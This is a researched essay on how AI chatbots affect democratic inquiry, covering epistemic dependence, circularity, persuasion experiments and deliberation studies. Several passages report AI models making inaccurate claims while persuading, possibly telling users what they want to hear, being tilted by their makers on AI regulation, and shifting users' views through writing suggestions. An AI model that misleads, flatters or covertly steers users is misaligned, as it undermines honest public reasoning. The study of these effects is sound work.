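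Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups divided up the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If knowledge required every knower to hold all the evidence, nobody would know what the experiment found. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects Hardwig's view that people who defer to them believe without evidence.

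Hardwig wrote long before chatbots existed, but his conditions for deferring to authority help to identify when depending on a chatbot does harm. He held that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. A chatbot's answer may rest on a careful study or on a claim that nobody ever checked, and the wording can look the same in both cases. Links to sources help if users sometimes follow them. Hardwig also limited his argument to claims for which evidence exists. A resident can defer to a chatbot about how loud a data centre will be, but if she also defers about how much noise to accept, she has not formed a volition.

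Hardwig accepted that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome. He added that an expert's bias matters less among other experts, because they can test the arguments and will detect the bias. Both points raise problems in AI policy, where interested parties supply the AI and the people who should check it may be using it too.

### Companies that supply the means of inquiry

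Lindblom's idea of circularity applies unusually directly to AI policy. A citizen who wants to understand a proposed rule for AI companies may ask a chatbot that one of those companies built. If its answers shape what she then asks of officials, officials who respond to her may partly be responding to the company. Mobil's advertisement against Lindblom appeared in somebody else's newspaper, where readers could see who had paid for it. An AI company, by contrast, owns the chatbot, which answers questions about AI law in the same tone as questions about settled facts.

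Wihbey describes a similar loop in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Alignment assumes that people acquire their values at least partly independently of AI. If AI has already shaped those values, he argues, the result is only "AI aligning with itself".

This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. Staff may believe their industry's account of what regulation does, much as Lindblom thought elites came to believe their own messages. A chatbot could also fairly and accurately describe the options that companies and officials are already discussing, but never mention any others. By Lindblom's standard this would be the more serious failing, because the user would have no sign that anything was missing.

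Coeckelbergh goes further, arguing that if people can no longer tell truth from fakes without AI, whoever controls AI will control the truth and, through it, the citizens. This argument assumes that people have no other way to check, a much stronger condition than circularity requires. Newspapers have reported for generations on laws that affect them, and readers could compare their coverage with other sources. AI companies also disagree about particular rules, since a requirement that one company can easily afford may burden its competitor. Their interests are closest on rules that would cost the whole industry money, so consulting a rival's chatbot offers the least protection on those rules.

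If ownership affects a company chatbot's answers, they should favour industry more on rules for AI companies than on comparable rules for drug or oil companies. If there is no such difference, this particular circularity is probably weak, although the chatbot could still favour business in general.

### A shared blind spot

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups, such as unions, reporters and residents' associations, each have a 20 percent chance of spotting a defect in an AI rule. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the chance that at least one group finds it is about 89 percent.

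Now suppose that relying on AI lowers each group's average chance of finding the defect to 0.1. If each group becomes less observant independently of the others, at least one still finds the defect 65 percent of the time. But suppose all the groups use the same tool, which hides the defect from everyone half the time and otherwise leaves their abilities unchanged. Then at least one group finds the defect 89 percent of the time when the tool doesn't hide it, or 45 percent of the time overall. Each group's average chance is 0.1 in both cases, so a study that tested groups one at a time could not tell the two cases apart.

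| Situation | Chance that at least one group finds the defect |
|---|---|
| Ten independent groups, each with a 0.2 chance | 89% |
| Ten independent groups, each with a 0.1 chance | 65% |
| One shared tool that hides the defect half the time | 45% |
| The same tool, but one group works without it | 55% |
| Two tools with unrelated blind spots, five groups using each | 56% |
| One shared tool that hides the defect half the time and otherwise doubles each group's chance to 0.4 | 50% |

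The calculation assumes that the groups are equally able, that the blind spot is total, that one discovery is enough for others to hear of it and act, and that the groups shared no blind spots before AI arrived. Lindblom would reject the last assumption because he thought the same schools and media had impaired everyone. If he was right, the starting figure of 89 percent is too high, and a tool whose blind spots matched the existing ones would add little harm. It would also be hard for any tool to blind a group that learns of a defect by suffering from it, which is why even one outsider raises the figure by ten points.

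Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, uses similar reasoning about agreement among experts. Some 97 percent of climate scientists accept that human activity contributes to global warming. Their agreement is trustworthy because they largely reached it separately rather than copying it from a few powerful colleagues. Dellsén concludes that the duty to think for oneself falls on people whom others consult, not on everybody about everything. In a local dispute, those people would include the neighbour who reads the planning documents and the reporter who explains them, so their independence matters more than that of the people who rely on them.

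### Groups that last

Farrell and Han think that much research on AI and democracy starts from the wrong picture of citizens, either as individuals who reason about the public good or as a randomly chosen panel that meets for a while and disbands. In their view, people mostly form their political wants as members of groups, and democracy depends on enduring publics, which are lasting groups, such as unions, parties and movements, formed around a shared problem. Members' views shape the group's shared understanding of what it wants, and that understanding shapes the members' views in turn. This feedback loop holds each public together.

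One of their examples is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to include patients and donor families with different ideas of fairness. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most participants could accept. Another example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres, rural organisers and child-care providers. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. The coalition held together, and its former director credited years of regular meetings in which members had practised negotiating their differences. In 2023 it helped win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority.

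AI could weaken groups of this kind at the fourth link, where people find allies. Farrell and Han's example is microtargeting, in which a campaign sends a different message to each type of voter. This is cheaper than building a coalition and may win an election, but it leaves supporters with few ties to one another when their interests diverge. Chatbots may pose a similar risk even without a campaign, because people who take a complaint to one may understand it better yet never meet the neighbours who share it.

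Farrell and Han suggest that an AI system for finding common ground might help an organisation whose members have competing interests, and they call for research on the question. They do not predict that AI will weaken enduring publics. They also accept that strong groups can do great harm, as civic associations did in Weimar Germany by helping the Nazis rise. Loyalty can help a group sustain a long inquiry, but it can just as easily keep members from examining what they believe.

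### How AI could strengthen inquiry

One advantage companies have over other groups is knowledge, which AI makes much easier to acquire. Residents like those in Brighton could now use a chatbot to draft open-records requests and search the documents they receive. The developer can use chatbots too, but it probably gains less because it already employs people to do this work. Despite his worries, Wihbey thinks generative AI should, in theory, make citizens better informed than they could have been in any earlier era.

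Cheap expertise helps most at the first two links. It also helps people argue their case in writing, though it gives them no votes or money, and companies may be able to pay for better systems or flood officials with automated messages. The benefit could still outweigh the harm from a substantial shared blind spot. In the illustration, a tool that doubled each group's chance of spotting a defect would leave the public better off as long as its blind spot hid fewer than about one defect in ten.

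AI can also widen the range of options that people know about. A chatbot can quickly explain Lindblom's little-known scheme for steering production through government purchases and list the objections to it. Users have to ask, however, and impairment may keep them from thinking of the question. If people hide unpopular opinions from one another, as Wihbey says they do, some may find it easier to explore a doubt privately with a chatbot than to raise it at a meeting.

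Competition among AI providers offers some protection against any one company's blind spots. In the illustration, a second tool with unrelated blind spots raises the chance of discovery from 45 to 56 percent. The improvement is smaller if developers train their models on much of the same text and the models therefore omit the same things. Open disagreement between chatbots would not prove that the public was thinking independently. Dellsén describes a community in which two people think for themselves and disagree, while half of the others copy one and half copy the other. Only those two people have examined the question, even though the community looks as divided as possible.

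Lindblom's example of careful shoppers may fit chatbots better than politics. If a few demanding users compare answers and publicise the errors, the company may correct its model for everyone. This works less well the more a chatbot adapts its answers to each user.

Earlier fears about new media are another reason for caution about the pessimistic case. Scholars in the twentieth century worried that television would distract or indoctrinate the public, and later scholars worried that social media would seal people in bubbles, away from opposing views. Coeckelbergh cites research showing that people interested in politics use a wide variety of media, and he makes his argument conditional on such bubbles existing. Farrell and Han note a body of research suggesting that people who see radical material online have mostly gone looking for it. Silva admitted to Hendrix that her concerns echo a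 long history of anxiety about technology, and that "we're okay still".

Lindblom would have disputed that last remark. He thought the media kept some opinions in place, and studies that count changed minds would miss those opinions. Chatbots also differ from television and social media because they give each user a finished answer to her own question. The history is therefore better evidence against a sudden collapse of public inquiry than against a slow decline.

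AI persuasion is probably also weaker in ordinary life than in experiments. Participants read what the researchers give them, whereas most people can stop reading whenever they like. Opposing campaigns can use the same tools, so some of their effects should cancel out, at least where both sides have similar resources. People also discuss politics with friends and colleagues, who may talk them out of what they have read. Wihbey argues in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* that humans are not naturally gullible and have evolved strong ways of judging credibility, although these work only where people have trustworthy institutions to choose from. But weak persuasion would not reduce the risks from omitted facts or from people getting less practice at reasoning, because neither depends on changing anyone's mind.

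## Experiments with AI instructed to persuade

Experiments in which researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for a position are mainly relevant to the third link in the chain of self-correction, where people decide what they want.

### The standard design

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. A participant reads a statement about policy and rates her agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns her to talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade her to agree with the statement or, in the control group, with one that discusses something unrelated to politics. Afterwards she rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the persuasion group minus the average in the control group, so averages of 62 and 52 give an effect of 10 points. Researchers usually adjust this difference for participants' initial ratings.

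Because participants get their conversation at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and researchers can attribute the difference in their answers to the conversation. They need the control group because people often give different answers when asked the same question twice.

An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

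### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 language models were instructed to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations shifted participants' views by an average of 9.4 points. A conversation moved people 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the initial effect remained.

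Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. They then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

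Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in the United States, although it found no clear advantage for interaction either. These results weaken the fear that campaigns will use AI to find each voter's psychological weak spot, but they do not address Farrell and Han's concern that microtargeting leaves supporters with few ties to one another.

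The models were most persuasive when they offered facts, or claims that looked like facts. Hackenburg and Tappin's team instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Instructions to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

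The models' accuracy tended to fall as their persuasiveness rose. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers tested against professionals, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

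Inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the claims persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign could therefore insist on accuracy without necessarily losing much influence, but it would have little incentive to pay for fact-checking.

### Voters in three countries

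*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one side. In every setting, the conversations shifted preferences and voting intentions, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The paper concludes that such dialogues "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025).

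The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so knowing its purpose did not fully protect them. Policy arguments with facts and evidence persuaded them more than talk about a candidate's personality. However, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attributed this to imbalances in what the models "know", and noted that the inaccuracies occurred even when the models had instructions to be truthful. If they are right, a chatbot can mislead one side's voters more than the other's without anyone intending it.

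The effects were larger than researchers usually report for political advertising, but the studies differ in their participants and settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, therefore tested chatbots and a campaign video on the same population. They asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. A 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four AI models raised it by an average of 20.3. These figures count people who crossed into support, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. A typical conversation ran for seven turns and took much longer than the video, so the chatbots had more time as well as a different format.

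Chen and colleagues tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Of the four tested in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, and xAI's Grok 4 was the least persuasive. Newer models have since replaced all four, so their order matters less than the size of the differences between them. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect was 16.7 percentage points and Grok's was 10.7. A campaign's choice of AI supplier could therefore affect its results.

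### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. This comparison matters because a campaign that already employs such people gains little from a chatbot unless the chatbot is better or cheaper. The study included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, recorded between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a human or an AI. The policy conversations covered ten British issues and typically lasted 14 minutes. Each of the six AI models tested had been a leading model at some point in the previous two years.

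The AI beat three groups of people, each stronger than the last. The first was 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The second was 87 of the top performers from a three-week tournament with 1,154 competitors. The third was 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later study added 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. They did slightly worse than the top tournament performers.

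| Persuader | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, to help them catch up with the AI. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. The 6.0 is higher than the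 4.6 in the table because it uses only the AI conversations from the debaters' first study, while the 4.6 uses pooled data.

Limiting the AI worked better. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

No individual clearly beat the AI either. The highest estimate for any of the 275 people who argued about policy in the first two studies was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans.

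Most of the effect eventually disappeared. In September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A shift that lasts ten months is unlikely to come only from participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Still, a campaign trying to influence an election would have to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or keep repeating them, and the study did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

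### Why volume matters

The handicap test is good evidence that the AI's lead depended on how much it wrote and how fast, rather than on greater charm or a better understanding of people, because an AI made slower and terser kept its other abilities but lost its lead. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Listeners' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points, about twice the drop in their ratings of how well the AI had understood them.

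Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, but the experimenters changed length and speed together and did not vary the number of claims on its own. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations that their data cannot separate. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The difference matters for inquiry because people learn something when they find a consideration they had overlooked, but not when they are merely impressed by the length of a list.

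Other experiments also suggest that volume is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues gave their models the instruction that had worked best in Britain, which was to use information. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) kept the facts about American defence spending constant and changed only the values that the chatbot appealed to. This was enough to shift people's budget choices, and some of those whose values clashed with the chatbot's moved the other way. The study is a weak basis for generalising because it covered one issue with 336 participants, and especially because about a third of the people recruited dropped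 out or failed to finish.

The rules of the contest may also have exaggerated the AI's lead. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human messages, though a real canvasser can paste in a prepared paragraph. The humans also could not type while they waited for a reply, and people speak much faster than the debaters typed. The debaters were all trying to persuade strangers, while much political persuasion happens between people who know and trust each other.

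### Who gains when access is unequal

If the AI's advantage comes from volume, money once spent on skilled persuaders can buy more arguments instead. Large companies and campaigns could replace the canvassers they now hire with AI. Small groups could gain more in relative terms, because they could never afford canvassers. Kobi Hackenburg, in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), stressed that people can tune "very small, widely-available models" to be as persuasive as massive ones. Some of these run on a laptop, so a residents' association or a foreign influence operation could use one.

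Equal access to the technology would not give the two sides equal influence, because they also have to reach people. Suppose a company persuades 2 percent of voters to hold a conversation as effective as those in the 2026 study. Average opinion among all voters would move by 0.02 × 12.9, or about 0.26 points. If an opposing group with the same chatbot reaches 1 percent of voters, and its conversations work equally well in the other direction, the company still gains 0.13 points. After ten months, even the unopposed campaign's effect would be only about 0.04 points. The percentages for reach are invented, but they show why an advertising budget or a list of phone numbers could matter more than a better model. Conversations of this kind would probably rarely move a nation's opinion very far, though small shifts can decide a close election.

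The companies that build the models have a different kind of power. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a company could decide which positions its models will argue for, giving it influence even if everyone had equal access. This was mostly hypothetical at the time of Chen and colleagues' experiments, because the models accepted the assigned side in every conversation of the first experiment and refused in only one conversation of the second. But a company that made its chatbot reluctant to argue for strict AI rules, while leaving it free to argue against them, would tilt the debate without publishing anything itself. This would be the kind of circularity Lindblom described, and users might notice it only by asking for both sides.

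### From opinion to action

Officials respond to pressure, but people can agree with a cause without acting on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to act. The study recruited 14,779 British adults and had chatbots ask them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

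The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. Across eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies. Helping people plan how they would act produced more signatures, and a mixture of all the techniques produced the most.

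These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, so they do not show that a person's opinions are unrelated to her actions. They also rest on only 15 and 8 data points and could miss a moderate relationship, particularly as all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. Comparing participants by their prior support for the petition is more informative. Attitudes moved mostly among people who did not already support it, while signing rose mostly among people who did.

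Many complaints fail because the people who share them never act, so mobilising those people could strengthen self-correction. It could also fill an official's inbox with signatures from people who have thought no harder about the issue than before. A council that receives 500 signatures cannot tell which has happened. If it discounts petitions for that reason, residents who organised without AI lose influence too.

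Donations followed a similar pattern at first. In the contest with human experts, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, even though their firm had raised money for that charity for years. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what they gave.

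### Conspiracy beliefs

The same technique can reduce false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a chatbot answered people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Wise and colleagues' summary is that personalised, fact-based dialogue reduced belief, even among the most committed believers. This is some of the best evidence that AI can help people probe. A committed believer may know more about her theory than anyone she talks to, and a friend who disagrees may run out of answers or patience. A chatbot can respond to the specific evidence she finds convincing.

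A chatbot can also convince people of false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Costello and others, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. So a chatbot's ability to correct false beliefs does not guarantee that somebody will use it for that purpose. The user's protection comes from whatever makes the chatbot track the truth, including its training, its instructions and any checks on its claims.

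### Paid listeners who hear one side

The experiments are much less informative about how often such conversations change opinions outside a study, mainly because researchers pay people to take part. In the 2025 British experiments, participants could leave after two turns and keep their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. This suggests they found the conversations interesting, but they had already agreed to take part in a survey.

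Hackenburg and colleagues report that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, so field tests are feasible. A good field test would randomly choose which voters receive the messages and compare everyone in both groups, including those who never reply. This would measure reach and persuasion together, and the estimated effect would almost certainly be smaller than one based only on people who finish a conversation. A test of voluntary exposure would also have to record who chooses to talk, because people may seek out chatbots that share their views. These tests would not cover opinion changes during ordinary use, when nobody has instructed the chatbot to persuade.

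The policy experiments also gave participants one advocate per issue. Hearing a strong case from two opposing chatbots might leave average opinion unchanged but give people a much better grasp of the issue, or just confuse them. To find out, researchers would have to present the two chatbots in random order and test people's understanding as well as their opinions. It would be a bad sign if people mostly sided with whichever chatbot spoke last.

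These experiments hardly cover AI policy. Opinions on it may be easier to move than opinions on immigration or wages, since people have had less time to form them and know less about the subject. In the 2026 contest, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This is only slight support, because it compares the AI's lead and not its total effect. The result also suggests that Lindblom's attentive minority would be protected somewhat by what they already know, but not very much.

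The choice of issues creates another gap. For their first experiment in 2025, the researchers picked policies with moderate public support, because a rating that starts near 0 or 100 has little room to move. This makes sense for measuring persuasion, but it leaves out questions that nearly everyone agrees on, which Lindblom thought were the most likely to conceal impairment.

### Whether persuasion is impairment

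Even Chen and colleagues, who worry about AI persuasion, call persuasion "a legitimate and central feature of democratic discourse". A 13-point effect might mean that people heard relevant facts for the first time. If so, an effect of zero would be more troubling, because it would show that people ignore evidence.

One reason for doubt is that listeners were poor at telling good evidence from bad. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so their reports of learning something are weak evidence that they did. But this was equally true with human persuaders, and some models were more accurate than the humans. Whether AI makes matters worse depends on what it replaces, and a careful chatbot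 might well be better than a campaign leaflet.

An advocate's selection of claims is a problem even when every claim is true. Suppose an advocate could find 37 true claims in favour of a policy whether it was good or bad. The number of claims then gives a listener no reason to change her belief, because she would have heard just as many either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). She can still learn from the claims themselves if they are new to her and she has some idea of what the advocate left out, but after one conversation with one advocate she may have no such idea.

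In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues assigned each chatbot to argue against the participant's existing view. People who opposed a policy moved towards it, and people who supported it moved away, though by less. It is hard to tell from these shifts alone whether people's views improved. If each group simply adopted the opposite conclusion, they cannot both have moved closer to the right answer. But if both groups had been overconfident because they had heard mostly one side, hearing the other may have made each more reasonable.

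People take some account of where an argument comes from. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an American experiment with 2,144 people in which ChatGPT argued against what most economists regard as misconceptions about the economy. It persuaded people less when they had first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. This could be healthy scepticism about a possibly slanted source, or a partisan excuse to ignore good evidence. Which it is depends on whether the economists are right, and Lindblom would not have assumed that they were.

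These experiments mainly measure ratings, signatures and donations, and a person can give all three without knowing of any alternative to her new opinion.

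## Experiments on relying on AI to learn and reason

A chatbot can change people's views even when nobody has instructed it to persuade them. Even if their views stay the same, it can affect how much they learn, how sure they feel and how well they reason afterwards. These effects bear on the first four links in the chain of self-correction, but they are harder to judge than deliberate persuasion. When people's views change after an ordinary conversation, researchers need some way to tell whether they changed for good reasons.

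### How a deliberative poll works

One possible yardstick is the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue given the time and resources to consider it carefully. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens, then give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the proposals in small, structured groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards they retake the survey, and the organisers compare the average answers before and after.

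Participants in deliberative polls usually learn something, and average opinion often shifts substantially. The parties can also move closer together on complex policy questions that divide them. Someone has to choose what goes into the briefing, so the procedure can't be free of bias. Lindblom would also have had reservations because he distrusted agreement as a goal. But a deliberative poll does make people hear competing accounts before they say what they want, which is much of what he thought public debate failed to do.

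### Ordinary conversations compared with deliberation

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used deliberative polls to judge the influence of chatbots that were not instructed to persuade. They took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, and recruited 4,088 Americans to discuss them with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Six of the proposals' twelve topics covered taxes, benefits, climate, energy and voting, and the other six covered rules for AI chatbots, such as how humanlike they should be, which sources they should cite and whether they may draw on a user's past conversations.

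Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to a chatbot, and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The only instruction to the chatbots in the policy conversations was to keep their model name and company secret. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, with almost no difference between chatbot rules and other issues. Individual ratings moved by an average of 1.30 points on chatbot rules and 0.94 on other issues. These averages count movement in either direction, and some of that movement occurs because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice.

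The average shifts tended to go the same way as in the earlier deliberative polls, both for the chatbot rules and for the other issues. Hewitt and colleagues found no such pattern among people who talked about travel, so talking about the issue seems to have mattered, not merely using a chatbot or thinking about the survey. The six models did not differ significantly in their influence, although participants enjoyed and trusted some more than others.

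The standard deviation of opinions, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, fell by 0.13 points after the deliberative polls but rose by 0.11 after chatbot conversations about general political issues and by 0.10 after those about chatbot rules. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations, at 0.03 points wider.

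The experiment did not establish that the conversations increased the spread. The increase was clear when researchers compared the same people before and after the conversations, but the comparison with the travel group gave a p-value of 0.07. If discussing policy had no effect on the spread, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. There is better evidence that the conversations failed to bring people together than that they drove them apart.

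These results give some support to people who think AI helps the public inquire. A ten-minute conversation at home moved average opinion in the same direction as a far more expensive procedure with moderators and experts. It did so even on rules for chatbots, where circularity would lead us to expect answers that suit the companies. However, the earlier poll on chatbots was a "Community Forum" that carried the name of Meta, a chatbot maker, and its topics concerned how chatbots should behave. The experiment did not cover rules on who pays when a chatbot causes harm, in which a company has more at stake.

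Similar shifts may also come from different kinds of thinking. The experts who prepared the briefings and the developers who trained the models may have drawn on much the same writing and so omitted the same alternatives. An average does not show whether people weighed the objections or just accepted a list of points.

The pessimistic reading relies on the absence of other people from the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear more than fellow citizens would have, although they did not test this. Lindblom would not have minded a wider spread of opinion in itself, because he judged a society partly by its discord over ends. A higher standard deviation could be a good sign, if people had followed their different interests and experiences to different conclusions, or a bad one, if they had kept their old opinions and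 only gained better arguments for them. Either way, talking only to a chatbot does not help a resident find allies.

### Asking versus searching

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that people learn less deeply from an AI summary than from a web search, even when both give them the same core facts, because searchers have to find sources and fit them together themselves. Seven experiments with 10,462 participants supported this prediction. In one test, 1,501 people rated advice that participants had written after using either an AI model or a search engine, without knowing which. They found the AI-based advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

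The ratings matter because many people rely on a neighbour's account of something like a zoning plan. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants were paid the same however good their advice was, so a neighbour may try harder than they did.

Two other studies found no disadvantage. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, asked 1,147 British residents to research climate change, immigration, criminal justice or COVID-19 policy with a chatbot or a search engine. Research strengthened belief in true statements and weakened belief in false ones, by nearly the same amount with either tool. The effect of research was 0.26 on the study's scale, and the difference between the tools was 0.02. Chatbot users finished in about 18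 minutes and search engine users in about 20. The researchers used older chatbots that mostly could not search the web, and they note that most search engines now show AI summaries, so the two tools are less distinct today.

*Search or Chat?* (Yu et al., 2026) tested something closer to probing. Its 194 participants listed arguments for and against a familiar proposal, such as banning bottled water or requiring school uniforms, then researched it with a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Afterwards, chatbot users listed an average of 2.77 new arguments and search users 2.58. Chatbot users' written reasoning scored 2.82 out of 4 and search users' 2.85. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the sample was small. Given the reported margins of error, chatbot users in general might learn between 0.4 fewer and 0.8 more new arguments than search users. Chatbot users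 also spent eight minutes on the task, compared with five and a half for search users, so they may have learned more slowly.

The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Recognising a true statement or listing an argument requires less synthesis than writing advice for somebody else. The topics also differed, and most adults have heard the arguments for and against school uniforms many times. Yu and colleagues suggest that newer and more complex debates might show a difference, and AI policy is one of these. For now, the evidence suggests that chatbots are about as good as search for learning political facts. It is less certain whether they are as good for building an explanation of one's own.

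### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People also use AI to write, and its suggestions can influence their opinions as well as their text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant that the researchers set up to suggest text favouring one side. The suggestions affected both the opinions expressed in the posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the writers' answers in a survey afterwards.

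A resident might use such an assistant to write a letter to the council. She asked for help with wording, so she may not be watching for an argument, whereas participants in many persuasion experiments knew the chatbot's purpose. If the assistant leans one way on AI rules, the council receives the company's leaning under the resident's name, and she may come to share it. This would be an especially direct form of circularity.

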